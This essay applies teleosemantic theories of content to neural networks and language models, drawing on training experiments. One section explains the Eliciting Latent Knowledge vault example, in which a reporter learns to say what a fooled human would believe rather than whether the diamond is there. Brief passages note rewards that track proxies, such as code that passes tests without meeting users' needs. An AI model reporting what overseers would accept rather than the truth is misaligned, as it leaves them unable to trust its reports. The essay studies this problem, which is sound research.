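Suppose annotators mislabelled 20 wasps in the training set as flies. Whenever the network gives one of these wasps a low score for "fly", training raises the score. This corrects a mistake if S means "labelled 'fly'", but encourages the network to misrepresent a wasp if S means "fly". Nothing like this can happen to a frog, because labelling something as food doesn't change how well it nourishes the frog.

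Flies are still part of the explanation, because most pictures labelled "fly" got that label because a fly was there. How much the flies contribute depends on where the labels came from. If the annotators saw only the photographs, they would have given a lifelike plastic fly the same label as a real one, so the labels record what looks like a fly to a person. If an entomologist caught and examined each insect, the plastic fly would have been labelled "not a fly", and the labels would contain information that the pictures lack. Similarly, a doctor can label a scan by looking at it or by waiting for the biopsy. The program would calculate the corrections in the same way in both cases, but the disease can affect the label other than through its appearance on the scan only if the doctor uses the biopsy.

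If S means "labelled 'fly'", it is false of every picture the network receives after training, even excellent pictures of flies, because new photographs have no labels. S could instead mean "the annotators would label this 'fly'", which can be true of a new picture. But then S is about the hypothetical behaviour of people, which seems a strange thing for an insect detector to represent, so the adequacy problem arises again.

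### Answers and consequences

Not all training uses labels. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, contrasts supervised learning, where the feedback gives the correct output, with reinforcement learning, where it gives a consequence of the output. His example of supervised learning is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorted pictures into 1,000 categories. After each training picture, the program supplied the correct label and adjusted the weights. AlexNet's answer had no effect on which picture came next.

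In reinforcement learning, the system receives a number, called a reward, after each action, along with the next state of its environment, which depends partly on that action. The feedback does not specify what the system should have done. Butlin's example is DQN, a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, with the game score as its reward.

An action may earn nothing at the time and still be necessary for earning points later. To handle this, DQN uses a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each action, the program moves this estimate in the direction of the error

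R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a game has a key that opens a door, and opening the door earns 10 points and ends the game. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate by half the error. The first time the system opens the door, the error is 10, so the estimate for opening it rises to 5. The next time the system picks up the key, it gets no points, but the estimate for opening the door makes the error 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for picking up the key rises to 2.25.

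In DQN, an internal state that detects keys would become useful because keys open doors, and no annotator had to label the keys. If some keys were useless copies, they would lower DQN's value estimates even if they looked exactly like the real ones. In this respect, DQN is closer to the frog than to the fly classifier.

Butlin uses the contrast to argue that DQN is an agent and AlexNet is not, rather than to choose between contents. He also thinks that both kinds of training give functions to features of a network, and that a feature's function is to bring about the effect that caused training to stabilise it. If he is right, the relevant effect was agreement with the labels for AlexNet and a higher score for DQN, and the score depended on what happened in the game.

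Butlin imagines engineers recording what a system like DQN does in every state and using supervised learning to train a second network to copy it. The copy might play just as well, but Butlin denies that it would be an agent, because its training did not depend on the results of its actions. The same reasoning seems to apply to content. The copy picks up keys, but it was never rewarded for opening doors. Training corrected it whenever its move differed from the recorded one, so its internal state might mean "the recorded player picks something up here". If training fixes content, two networks could play identically but represent different things.

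### Rewards written in code

Engineers often write the reward as a few lines of code, and reading the code can rule out some candidates for what the network was selected for. Suppose the farmer's robot now learns to pick peaches by reinforcement, and earns a point whenever the reading on a scale under its basket rises by more than 100 grams. The code rules out being orange and round as what earned the points, because a green peach of the right weight would have earned one and a light orange ball would not.

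But a stone would have earned a point too. Perhaps no stone ever reached the basket during training, so peaches and sufficient weight always went together. We could still tell from the code that weight earned the point, just as we can tell from the holes in Sober's toy that it sorts the balls by size and not by colour. The code therefore narrows the candidates, but only to a proxy for what the farmer wanted.

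This is less of a worry in an Atari game, because scoring points is what counts as doing well in the game, whereas a scale reading is only evidence of peaches. Programming tasks for language models fall in between. Developers can reward a model when the code it writes passes a set of tests, which is a real consequence of running the code. But code can pass the tests and still not do what its users need.

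Natural selection depends on whether a frog is actually nourished, not on a sensor's reading, so a frog that swallows pellets starves even if its stomach feels full. Learning within an animal's lifetime is more like the robot's training. Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies no energy, and a rat can still learn where to find it, so the rat's taste receptors play the same part as the scale under the basket. The proxies have different origins, though, since sweet tastes became rewarding because sweet foods nourished the rat's ancestors, while the scale became rewarding because a farmer wanted peaches.

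### The case for language models

Language models complicate the question further because their inputs and outputs are usually text. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model receives part of a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training then raises the probability of the token that actually came next. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the apparent problem with an octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two castaways. It learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually answers one castaway in the other's place. The intuition is that the octopus can send what reads as a sensible message about coconuts without its signals referring to coconuts.

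Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training can connect a language model's internal states to the world. They require that the states carry information about things in the world and that the model's history give the states the function of carrying it. The information can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned of it from others, and a language model could get information about the world from people in the same way.

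The requirement about history is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from ultimate functions that it performs by predicting tokens, such as describing something accurately. Predicting a token only requires matching the text, but an accurate description also has to match the facts, so a model with that function could misrepresent them.

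Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training. People compare a model's answers according to norms that usually include truthfulness. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these preferences, then train the language model to get high scores from it. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the language model acquires the function of producing true statements, because its success in training partly depended on whether its answers matched the facts.

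Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2023 paper and its 2025 revision differ on models trained without this later stage. In 2023, they considered such models less obvious candidates for worldly functions, and looked for those functions in what a model picks up from examples in its prompt, though these would not last beyond the conversation. They thought it clearer that training involves learning than that it involves the right kind of selection, but suggested that learning might be enough. In the revision, they refer to selection pressures and base one of their two main arguments on pre-training. They claim, tentatively and only for limited domains, that predicting text can select for internal states that track what the text is about.

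The leading example of a text-trained network that seems to represent the world is Othello-GPT, which learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers found that its internal states encoded which squares were occupied and by which player. This is good evidence that predicting a text can produce states that correspond to something other than the text. But it is a limited test of what those states represent, because the rules of Othello and the list of moves together determine the position on the board. In any legal game, "this square is black" is true exactly when "these moves leave this square black" is true. If a computer generated the games, there was also no physical board for the states to be about.

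The revised version also explains why images or a robot body would not be enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider CLIP, a model trained on images together with text, a poor candidate for worldly content because it lacks the right kind of learning. SayCan puts a language model in charge of a robot, but the success or failure of the robot's actions never changes the language model, so they think that the body contributes nothing to what the model's states are about. They are more hopeful about robots whose training does adjust the model to perform physical tasks. (If that training consists of copying recorded demonstrations, these robots have the same problem as the network that copied DQN.)

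A note in the revised version sets aside worries about whether content is determinate. That is reasonable in a paper about whether language models can represent the world at all, but it leaves the disjunction problem unsolved. Even if training favours states that track the world, it may equally favour states that track something else.

### Probable text and true text

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about training on human feedback but not about pre-training. He imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that few people hear of it for a while. If a model then completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw", the sentence is false, but it still matches what people write, which is all that pre-training would have rewarded.

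The loss used in pre-training shows this. Suppose a training set contains 100 passages in which a city follows "the capital of Australia is", and the city is Canberra in 70 of them and Sydney in 30. The loss for each passage is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the city that came next. A model that assigns 0.7 to Canberra and 0.3 to Sydney has an average loss of about 0.61. A model that assigns 0.99 to Canberra and 0.01 to Sydney is closer to the truth, but its average loss is about 1.39, so pre-training would make it less truthful.

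The model may still have a use for the facts. Suppose that 50 of the passages come from atlases, which all say Canberra, and the other 50 from online posts, 20 of which say Canberra and 30 Sydney. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of source can be nearly certain of Canberra in the atlases and give Sydney 0.6 in the posts, which lowers its average loss to about 0.34. A state that tracked the real capital could help. Williams makes a similar point with a model that has to imitate somebody who is bad at geography. It might start from the real capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth, but it might equally rely on a record of which words go together in which kinds of text. In the Australian example, "is the capital" and "is the city that atlases call the capital" fit the training equally well.

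Williams proposes an experiment to separate such candidates. Researchers would alter a model's internal states so that the relations among them more closely match either the real relations between countries and capitals or the statistics of the words, then see which change improves the model's performance more. The experiment is possible because the real relations and the word statistics sometimes differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital. Williams adds that for a model with only pre-training, better performance has to mean more probable text. In 2023, Chen and colleagues altered the internal states for location in two such models, but they measured whether the models' answers were true, which the training had not rewarded.

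### Whether the link to the world is borrowed

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from teleosemantics and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. It argues that after pre-training, a language model's internal states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning (the later stages of training) redirects those states towards human beliefs. It also argues that a model can be competent about the world without representing it, at least where understanding is concerned.

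The movement of a bullfighter's cape provokes the bull, but many people think the colour red does. If most raters share this mistake, they will prefer answers that repeat it, and training will make such answers more likely. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the resulting model has the function of telling the truth and fails to perform it. But if the model's states represent human beliefs, it has made no mistake. The same disagreement arises over the wasps labelled "fly".

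Something similar holds for Williams's claim that training on human feedback selects for answers because they are appropriate to the facts. The facts affect training only through raters' beliefs, which influence their preferences, which in turn influence the reward model's scores. Each step can depart from the truth, so the language model could be learning what is true, what raters think is true, or what the reward model scores highly. The last is the nearest cause of the change in the language model's weights.

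Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, makes a related objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the paper responds to their revised version.) The frog's state is supposed to be about flies, and the frog itself goes hungry without them. Training changes a language model, but the raters are the ones who interact with the world, and the model receives a number that expresses someone's judgement of a piece of text. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world is borrowed from the raters.

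Cojocariu gives the example of settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their use of "outside" and "heavy" soon changes, because going outside can kill them and everything weighs less. The model keeps suggesting they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers have written. Cojocariu takes this to show that the model's states vary with text about a world rather than with the world itself.

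The example seems weaker than the objection it supports. Evolved states can also be out of date. The beetle's was when it met its first bottle, and it would stay out of date for much longer than the model's. We do not usually conclude that such states were never about anything in the world.

Selection that depends on somebody else's judgement is not obviously a problem either. Shepherds have bred sheepdogs for centuries by keeping the puppies of dogs that worked well. The shepherd's opinion affected which dogs were bred, but a sheepdog's internal states still seem to represent sheep, and few people would say they represent what a shepherd would approve of. Shepherds formed their opinions by watching where the sheep went, so a dog could do well for long only by moving sheep.

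If this is right, how firmly the judge's opinion depends on the facts matters more than the selection being borrowed. A rater who checks an answer about bulls against good research ties the reward to bulls much more closely than one who goes by what sounds right. But the sheepdog also sees the sheep, whereas a language model that works only with text has only the text to go on. Cojocariu can accept everything about the selection of sheepdogs and still insist on this difference.

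### Two ways to break the tie

The fly, the label and the pattern of pixels all help to explain how the classifier came to have S. Shea and the philosopher Marc Artiga both use explanation to choose between such candidates, and their proposals can be applied to both the frog and the classifier.

Shea prefers the condition that explains success most directly. According to Williams, Shea holds that frogs snapped at things that were small and black, but came to do so reliably because those things were flies, or nutritious. Being small and black explains the frog's success only through its connection with being food, so the frog fails when it catches something small and black that is not nutritious. Some will object that the colour also helped cause the success, since it triggered the snap. The reply would have to be that the colour explains why the frog snapped, but only the food explains why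 snapping benefited it.

Shea did not devise the rule for fly classifiers, but it extends to them easily. If success in training means a low loss, then S helped because it correlated with the label "fly". Its correlation with flies explains the low loss only because flies usually had that label. So the rule that gives the frog's state the content "food" rather than "small and black" gives S the content "labelled 'fly'" rather than "fly". Requiring the relevant condition to hold already when the state occurs would not exclude the label, because the label is in the file before the network receives the picture. To get the content "fly", one would have to define success as recognising flies and then show that training stabilised that rather than agreement with the file.

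Artiga's explanation-based theory ties content to what explains the selection of a representational system. In its simplest form, which may not be the form he would defend, it might give a different answer for the classifier. The labels explain each correction well enough. But thousands of separate corrections produced a single state that works for new pictures because flies resemble one another and annotators can recognise them. If the labels had been random, the network might have memorised them, but no state like S would have helped with new photographs. On this account, flies (or at least things that look like flies) are better candidates than labels for the content of S.

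Food explains each of the frog's successful snaps and also why the habit of snapping spread, so explaining the single success and explaining the overall result can both lead to food. For the classifier, the two explanations may differ, because the nearest cause of each correction is a label, while the insects explain why the corrections form a pattern. A teleosemanticist would therefore have to decide whether to explain the single correction or the overall result, a choice that seems to matter less for the frog.

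### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, gave the problem of labels a practical form. It discusses how to find out what an AI system has learned about its surroundings. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, learns to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would then appear to show the diamond in place, even though the predictor might internally represent that it was gone.

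To extract that information, the engineers train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" in cases where people are confident of the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe two reporters that could result. The direct translator reads from the predictor's internal states whether the diamond is there, while the human simulator works out what a person watching the video would say. For the state behind the answer "yes", the first corresponds to the content "the diamond is there" and the second to "a human would judge that it is there".

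If people are right in every training case, both reporters always give the correct answer, and the labels favour neither. Suppose instead that in five of 1,000 cases a thief's picture fooled the people who supplied the labels. The direct translator outputs "no" in those five cases and so matches only 995 of the labels, while the human simulator matches all 1,000. Training would then favour the human simulator, which the engineers want to avoid, so the mistaken labels do more than add noise.

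More careful labelling helps up to a point. If the engineers open the vault and change the five labels to "no", a reporter that simulates somebody watching the video will get those cases wrong. But a reporter could instead simulate somebody who has opened the vault. It would then disagree with the direct translator only when that person would be fooled too, for instance by a good glass copy. Each improvement in the labels rules out one version of "a human would judge that it is there" but leaves another that assumes a better-informed human. The remaining disagreements may be rarer, but they occur in the cases where people most need help.

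Shea's rule seems to favour the human's judgement here, because the diamond affects the reporter's loss only by affecting what people say about it. But the labels might be consistent with one another because diamonds usually stay where they are and people can usually see them. That explanation would favour the diamond, at least while people are seldom fooled.

Suppose weevils have hollowed out a squirrel's stored acorns but left the shells looking sound. The squirrel will go hungry that winter whatever an observer would have judged, so on Millikan's theory its state can mean that there is food in the store. If the squirrel cannot tell full shells from empty ones, then on Neander's theory the content of what it sees would not include that difference. In the vault, by contrast, the predictor may well have a state that distinguishes the diamond from its picture, but training on the labels does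 not reward the reporter for using it.

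## What training records and repeated training runs can show

Engineers can record what happens during a network's training, then repeat the training and change one thing at a time. Nobody can rerun the evolution of frogs with pale flies in the pond to see whether the state R would have evolved anyway. Experiments can therefore test claims about what training selected for, while claims about what helped ancestral frogs usually rest on inferences from living ones. This difference is the basis of an argument that networks have the milder disjunction problem, at least for an investigator.

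### What a full record contains

A complete record of a training run would include the training program, the examples and their labels, the order in which the program used them, the starting weights and the seed (a number from which the program generates all its "random" choices). An engineer can use these to repeat the training and get the same weights, apart from rounding differences between machines, which are tiny but can grow. Engineers usually save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every so often and rerun the steps in between if they need them. A copy of a network with 100 million weights takes up about 400 megabytes, so saving one after each of a million steps would fill 400 terabytes.

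With such a record of the cow network, one could find the photograph that raised the weight on greenness from 0.30 to 0.31. Our knowledge of the ancestry of frogs is far less detailed.

Few networks have training records as good as those of the Pythia language models, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023 with their training data, the order of the data and many checkpoints. People who have a model's weights often lack its training history. Researchers have studied Google's language model BERT intensively since its release in 2018, but when Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained new copies of it for *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, they had to use a later version of Wikipedia because they had no access to the original training data. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, could not compute their preferred measure for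 GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 because it depends on how often each word occurs in the training data, and those counts were unavailable. Companies that sell access to their most capable models generally publish neither the data nor the checkpoints, so only they could replay the training.

Even a perfect record of training does not extend beyond the data. It may not include whether a cow in a photograph was alive or made of fibreglass. That difference had no effect on the weights, but it matters if, as Millikan thinks, content depends on the conditions that explain past success.

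### Which weights lowered the loss

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, introduced a way of dividing each change in the loss among the weights, which they call loss change allocation. For a small step, the share of weight wᵢ is approximately

(∂L/∂wᵢ) × Δwᵢ

where L is the loss on the whole training set and Δwᵢ is how far the weight moved. A negative share means that the weight helped to lower the loss.

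In the cow network with two inputs and no middle layers, for example, the slope of the loss was initially −0.5 for the shape's weight and −1 for the ground's. The first step moved these weights by 0.05 and 0.10. Multiplying each slope by the weight's movement gives shares of −0.025 and −0.10, which add up to −0.125. The loss fell by only about 0.117 because the slopes became shallower as the weights moved. Lan and colleagues correct for this by also calculating the slopes partway through the step, which gives shares of about −0.023 and −0.094. Both calculations give the ground's weight 80% of the credit.

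Lan and colleagues trained several larger networks to classify handwritten digits or small photographs, and the results were much less tidy. Of the weights that affected the loss at a given step, only 50% to 58% lowered it on average, and the rest raised it. Individual weights kept switching between the two, so even one that lowered the loss overall raised it nearly half the time. This happens partly because each update uses a small batch of examples, which may not be representative, and partly because some steps are too large.

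These results suggest caution about inferring a function from a single update. On the account based on Millikan's derived functions, the connection from greenness acquired a function as soon as its weight rose to 0.31. But if nearly half of all such changes make the network worse on its whole training set, the rise is poor evidence that greenness was useful. The credit the weight accumulated over all of training would be better evidence.

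A weight's accumulated credit still doesn't show how training would have gone without that weight. In one of the photograph networks, the first and last layers both raised the loss overall. Training improved when Lan and colleagues kept the last layer fixed at its random starting values, but not when they fixed the first layer, because the other layers then helped less. The method also credits weights, not properties, so the ground's 80% is the same whether we describe the ground as grass or as something green. And because the method requires the slopes for the entire training set at every step, it is practical only for small and medium-sized networks.

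### Which examples were responsible

Data attribution traces a network's behavior to its training examples. The most direct way to measure an example's contribution is to train again without it and compare the two networks. Doing this for each of a million examples would take far too long, so researchers usually estimate the result from the gradients of the loss.

The cow network shows the idea behind such estimates. At the start of training, a step on any of its training photographs added 0.05 to the shape weight and 0.10 to the ground weight. A cow on sand has a shape input of 1 and a ground input of −2, so the step changed the network's output for that picture by 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × (−2), or −0.15. The shape contributed +0.05 and the ground −0.20. Every training photograph, whether of a cow or a camel, therefore made the network more likely to classify a cow on sand as a camel.

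Estimates of this kind are accurate for small changes in the weights, but the errors can build up over a long training run. The surest check is to retrain the network, which the estimate was meant to avoid. Removing a single example also reveals little when many others resemble it. If 10,000 photographs show cows on grass, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even though the network would not have come to depend on greenness without the whole set. It is then more useful to ask what a whole kind of example contributed, but somebody has to decide what the kind is. Ranking the photographs by influence does not help with that decision, because the most influential ones would all still show both cows and grass.

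### Training without a kind of example

Misra and Mahowald removed whole kinds of sentence from a language model's training data to study phrases like "a beautiful five days", which English speakers accept even though "a" does not normally go with a plural. They detected 2,448 such phrases, or about one in every 4,700 utterances, in a collection of about 100 million words. To pass each test, a model had to score a correct phrase above four corrupted versions of it, such as "a five beautiful days". Guessing would pass 6.25% of the tests. Models trained on the full collection passed about 70%, and models trained without the 2,448 phrases passed 47%.

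The phrases clearly helped, but the models must have learned much of what they needed from something else. Misra and Mahowald considered whether the models might have generalised from phrases like "the beautiful five days", from "a few days", or from sentences like "six months is a long time", which treat a plural as a single quantity. The models might also have picked up that adjectives follow "a" far more often than numbers do. The researchers removed each kind of evidence in turn, along with the original phrases, and added other text so that every model received the same amount. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference. Removing any of the others lowered the scores more than removing a large random set of utterances did.

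This would have been hard to guess from a list of the training data. "The beautiful five days" differs from the target phrase by one word, and the collection contained more than 15,000 phrases like it, so such phrases seem the obvious source.

Still, removing a set of sentences removes everything they have in common. Sentences like "six months is a long time" treat plurals as single quantities, but they are also about measurements such as lengths of time and distances. Misra and Mahowald's scores correct for how common each word is, but not for subject matter. A comparison run could leave out equally many sentences in which "months" and "miles" are ordinary plurals. If that did little harm, the treatment of plurals would be a more plausible explanation of their result. The disjunction problem therefore also applies to the experimenter's own categories, but another training run can make it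 less serious.

### Interfering with a network as it learns

Experimenters can also keep the data the same and change what happens inside the network. In a language model like BERT, components called attention heads determine how much the processing of each word draws on every other word. After training, some heads mostly connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Removing these heads from a trained model damages it more than removing others. Chen and colleagues point out that this does not show that the model needed the pattern to learn. As in biology, the pattern might be a by-product, like the thumping of the heart, or a leftover, like the human tailbone, that was once useful and is now only entangled with other parts of the system.

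To find out, they added a term to the loss that penalised attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the penalised models preferred the grammatical sentence in 67% of test pairs, compared with 74% for ordinary models. This is good evidence that the pattern contributed to learning grammar. But models that were rewarded for the pattern also scored 74%, and they were much worse at predicting hidden words, the task BERT is trained on, with a loss of 2.39 compared with 1.77 for ordinary models.

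Suppressing the pattern for only the first 3,000 steps lowered the loss slightly, to 1.75, although the advantage faded with longer training. When the suppression lasted much longer, the pattern never developed properly, even after the suppression ended. Chen and colleagues infer that the pattern competes with some other useful strategy early in training. If so, training can select for a pattern that lowers the loss at the time but interferes with learning something better.

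It is less clear which property of the pattern was responsible. Words grammatically related to a hidden word are often also close to it and informative about it, so the penalised models may have done badly because they made less use of informative words, regardless of grammar. Penalising attention to grammatically unrelated words that are equally close and informative would help to show whether the grammar mattered.

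In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) interfered more directly. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Ms Okafor" appears early in a text and "Ms" appears later, the head finds the earlier "Ms" and raises the probability of "Okafor". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that attaches to each word information about the word before it. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still gives this account, and adds that induction heads appear abruptly in training, just as models get much better at using their context.

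Singh and colleagues trained small models on sequences containing two handwritten characters, each with a randomly chosen label. One of the characters then appeared again, and the model had to give its label. Memorising labels didn't help because a character's label could change between sequences. For a long time the models did no better than guessing between the two labels in the sequence, and then their accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%.

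To explain the jump, the researchers held chosen internal signals at the right values from the start of training, a method they call clamping. When they supplied everything needed to find the right label, so that the model only had to learn to copy it, the loss fell smoothly, without a plateau. From a series of such runs, they concluded that the model had to develop three abilities together, because none is much use without the others. It had to attach information about the previous item, find the match, and copy the label. Singh and colleagues argue that studying checkpoints could have given them only correlations, which seems right, since a checkpoint contains whatever has developed so far, useful or not.

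The same work shows that removing a head can be a misleading test of whether training selected it. The models had eight heads in their second layer, all of which behaved to some extent like induction heads. Removing the strongest from a trained model reduced accuracy by only about 1%, and removing any other made almost no difference. But when Singh and colleagues trained the model again from the same starting weights with only one of the eight active, it learned the task whichever head they chose. The small effects of removal therefore don't show that most of the heads do nothing. Training can have selected a head for doing a job even if another would have taken over in its absence.

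The heads also developed in a different order in the two experiments. The head that emerged second in the full model was the third slowest when trained alone, possibly because the strongest head had sped up its development in the full model. So a training run with parts missing does not always show what each part did in the original.

### A hundred runs from one starting point

Repeating a run without deliberately changing the data or the network can also be informative. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier added to the end of the network.

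All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the usual kind. A model can do well on these by assuming that a sentence follows whenever all its words occur in the other sentence. That rule fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on examples like this ranged from 0% to 66.2%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that, among the same 100 models, those that used sentence structure and those that treated a sentence as a bag of words lie in separate basins of the loss. This suggests two distinct solutions rather than different degrees of one.

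The wide spread across the 100 copies suggests that the data, the loss and BERT's starting weights left a good deal to chance. If all the copies had come to rely on shared words, it would have been reasonable to think that they favoured that cue. But the spread is a fact about the training procedure. Each network still depends on particular cues, and its loss fell because it depended on them. So one network's training can have selected for the use of shared words even if the procedure did not clearly favour them over sentence structure.

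Small differences between training runs don't mean much unless there are many runs and the tests are large. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a single task. The smaller version's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the paper estimates that this would fall to 0.21 with unlimited test examples. Most of the apparent difference between runs therefore came from the particular examples in the test. For the larger version the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation came from differences between the networks. The range that McCoy and colleagues found is far too wide to be explained by the choice of test examples.

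### Bacteria in the freezer

Biologists can replay evolution too, if the organisms are small enough. In the best-known case, Richard Lenski's experiment, twelve separate populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have evolved for more than 68,000 generations. The review *Microbial Experimental Evolution* explains that researchers can freeze a sample of a population at any stage and restart the experiment from that sample. The frozen samples correspond to checkpoints, and the twelve populations correspond to repeated training runs.

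The populations' food contains citrate, which the original bacteria could not use. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to use it after 15 years, and that none of the others had done so after 30. In that population, bacteria that could use citrate then lived alongside bacteria that could not for more than 10,000 generations, until the second group died out. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) reran that part of the history to investigate why, in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*.

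Frozen samples can also help show whether an innovation depended on earlier mutations. If populations restarted from late samples evolve it more often than populations restarted from early ones, something that happened between the two sampling times probably made the innovation more likely.

Researchers can use these experiments to answer questions about selection much as they use repeated training, so networks have less of an advantage over bacteria than over frogs. They still have some advantage, because an engineer can hold one internal signal fixed while the rest of a network learns, which is much harder to do in a cell. With an animal that takes two years to breed, 68,000 generations would take 136,000 years.

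Biologists who study larger organisms have to find the causes of selection in other ways. Wade and Kalisz (1990), in *The Causes of Natural Selection*, discuss how to identify the cause of selection on a trait and re-examine the observational methods for doing so. An experimenter can change the trait, as Andersson did with the widowbirds' tails, or change the surroundings. For example, one could stock some ponds with dark flies and others with pale ones, then count the offspring of frogs with different sensitivities. The counts would be direct evidence of what selection favours in those ponds today, but only indirect evidence about the ponds where R evolved, because biologists have no frozen ancestral frogs to test.

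### What an altered run is evidence of

A sceptic could object that none of these experiments shows what the original network's states were selected for. The training record lists photographs but not which of their properties mattered, and every cow photograph in it also shows grass. If engineers replace the grass with sand and train again, they get a different network with a different history.

The filter with round holes, from Fodor's version of Sober's toy, suggests an answer. All the round marbles in the batch were red. Saying that the filter selects for roundness implies that a round green marble would also have gone through, although the batch contained none. We can test this by pouring one in. Similarly, saying that training selected for greenness implies something about how training would have gone if the cows had stood on sand. An altered run provides evidence about that, and the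 evidence can be good even if the run doesn't reproduce the original history.

Unlike a green marble, which leaves the filter as it was, every new photograph changes the network. McCoy and colleagues' results show how much can depend on the order of the examples and the classifier's starting weights together. So the result of a single altered run might be due to the disturbance and not to the missing property. The remedy is to train many networks each way. If 80 out of 100 networks trained on cows on grass mistook a cow on a beach for a camel, but only 5 out of 100 trained on cows in various places did, we could be fairly confident that the grass caused the mistake.

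That finding would be about networks trained in this way in general. To learn about a particular network, a better experiment is to restart training from a checkpoint saved just before the network began to depend on greenness, and change the backgrounds only from then on. The original network and the altered one then share their history up to that point.

Altered runs therefore work well for separable cues such as an animal's shape and the ground under it. They are less useful for properties that produce the same input, because different alterations can give conflicting results. If plastic flies had replaced the real ones while the pictures and labels stayed the same, the fly classifier's training would have gone just as before, so real flies seem to have made no difference. But if an entomologist had corrected the labels, training would have gone differently, which makes it seem that they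 did.

Both results are right. They differ because the labels are fixed in the first case and depend on the insects in the second. We have to decide whether the labels should stay fixed before we can use either result to assign a content, and we can't settle that with another training run.

Replaying evolution would not settle the dispute about the frog either. The machinery that produces R would probably not have spread if the flies had contained no nourishment, or if they had been pale and motionless, since frogs would then have missed them. Millikan and Neander could agree about the outcome of these and any other replays, because both accept that the flies' appearance and food value were part of the causal chain, but they disagree about which part of the chain gives R its content.

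### What further learning would correct

One response to these difficulties is to look for content in a system's future. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, arrives at this view by criticising Dretske, who held that a state represents what it indicated when learning gave it control over behaviour. If indicating something requires a perfect correlation with it during learning, the state could not have been wrong while the animal was learning, yet learners make mistakes all the time. If a weaker correlation is enough, a bird's state may have indicated houseflies, flies, prey and small dark specks all at once, and its content is indeterminate again.

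On Buckner's theory, a state represents the property it would probably come to indicate better in the system's environment if further learning from errors changed it. He gives the example of his three-year-old daughter, who saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. She had never been any better at telling cats from tigers, so her past does not obviously make this a mistake. But she was likely to learn the difference, and the state she expressed with "kitty" would then respond more reliably to cats. So the state already meant "cat", and she was wrong about the tiger.

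A frog that keeps snapping at pellets whatever happens has no content of this kind, although Buckner allows that it may have a simpler kind. This is a sensible way to distinguish the frog from the child. It also lets experimenters investigate content by giving an animal evidence of its mistake and watching whether its behavior changes.

Not just any correction will do. Buckner sets aside learning from labels, because whoever supplies the labels has already done the work of deciding what counts as a cow. He wants the system to detect its own errors by comparing what it predicted with what it then perceives. That seems to exclude the cow network even while it is being trained. A better candidate is a network that learns to predict its own next input, and Buckner builds his account around a model of this type, which other researchers proposed for part of the brain. (He is concerned with the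 contents of whole agents, so applying the theory to networks that are not agents is already a stretch.)

Suppose a network learns to predict the video from a camera on a farm. One of its states responds to cows, and also to a fibreglass cow that somebody has just put in the field. Engineers then freeze the weights, as they usually do before putting a network to use. Does the state still mean "cow"?

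The phrase "if learning changed it at all" might suggest that it does. If training resumed, the network would predict that the fibreglass cow was about to walk or graze, the predictions would fail, and the state would probably come to respond only to living cows. But Buckner also says we should not ascribe more ambitious contents to agents that are "constitutionally incapable" of improving when they get good evidence of their mistakes. With its weights frozen, the network will keep making the same mistake, as the frog does.

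The stricter reading fits the theory better. Buckner bases content on a system's own ability to notice and correct its errors, and here only the engineers have that ability. If the engineers' ability to retrain the network counted, it would be hard to explain why future evolution should not count too, so that a frog's state would mean "fly" because its descendants might evolve to ignore pellets.

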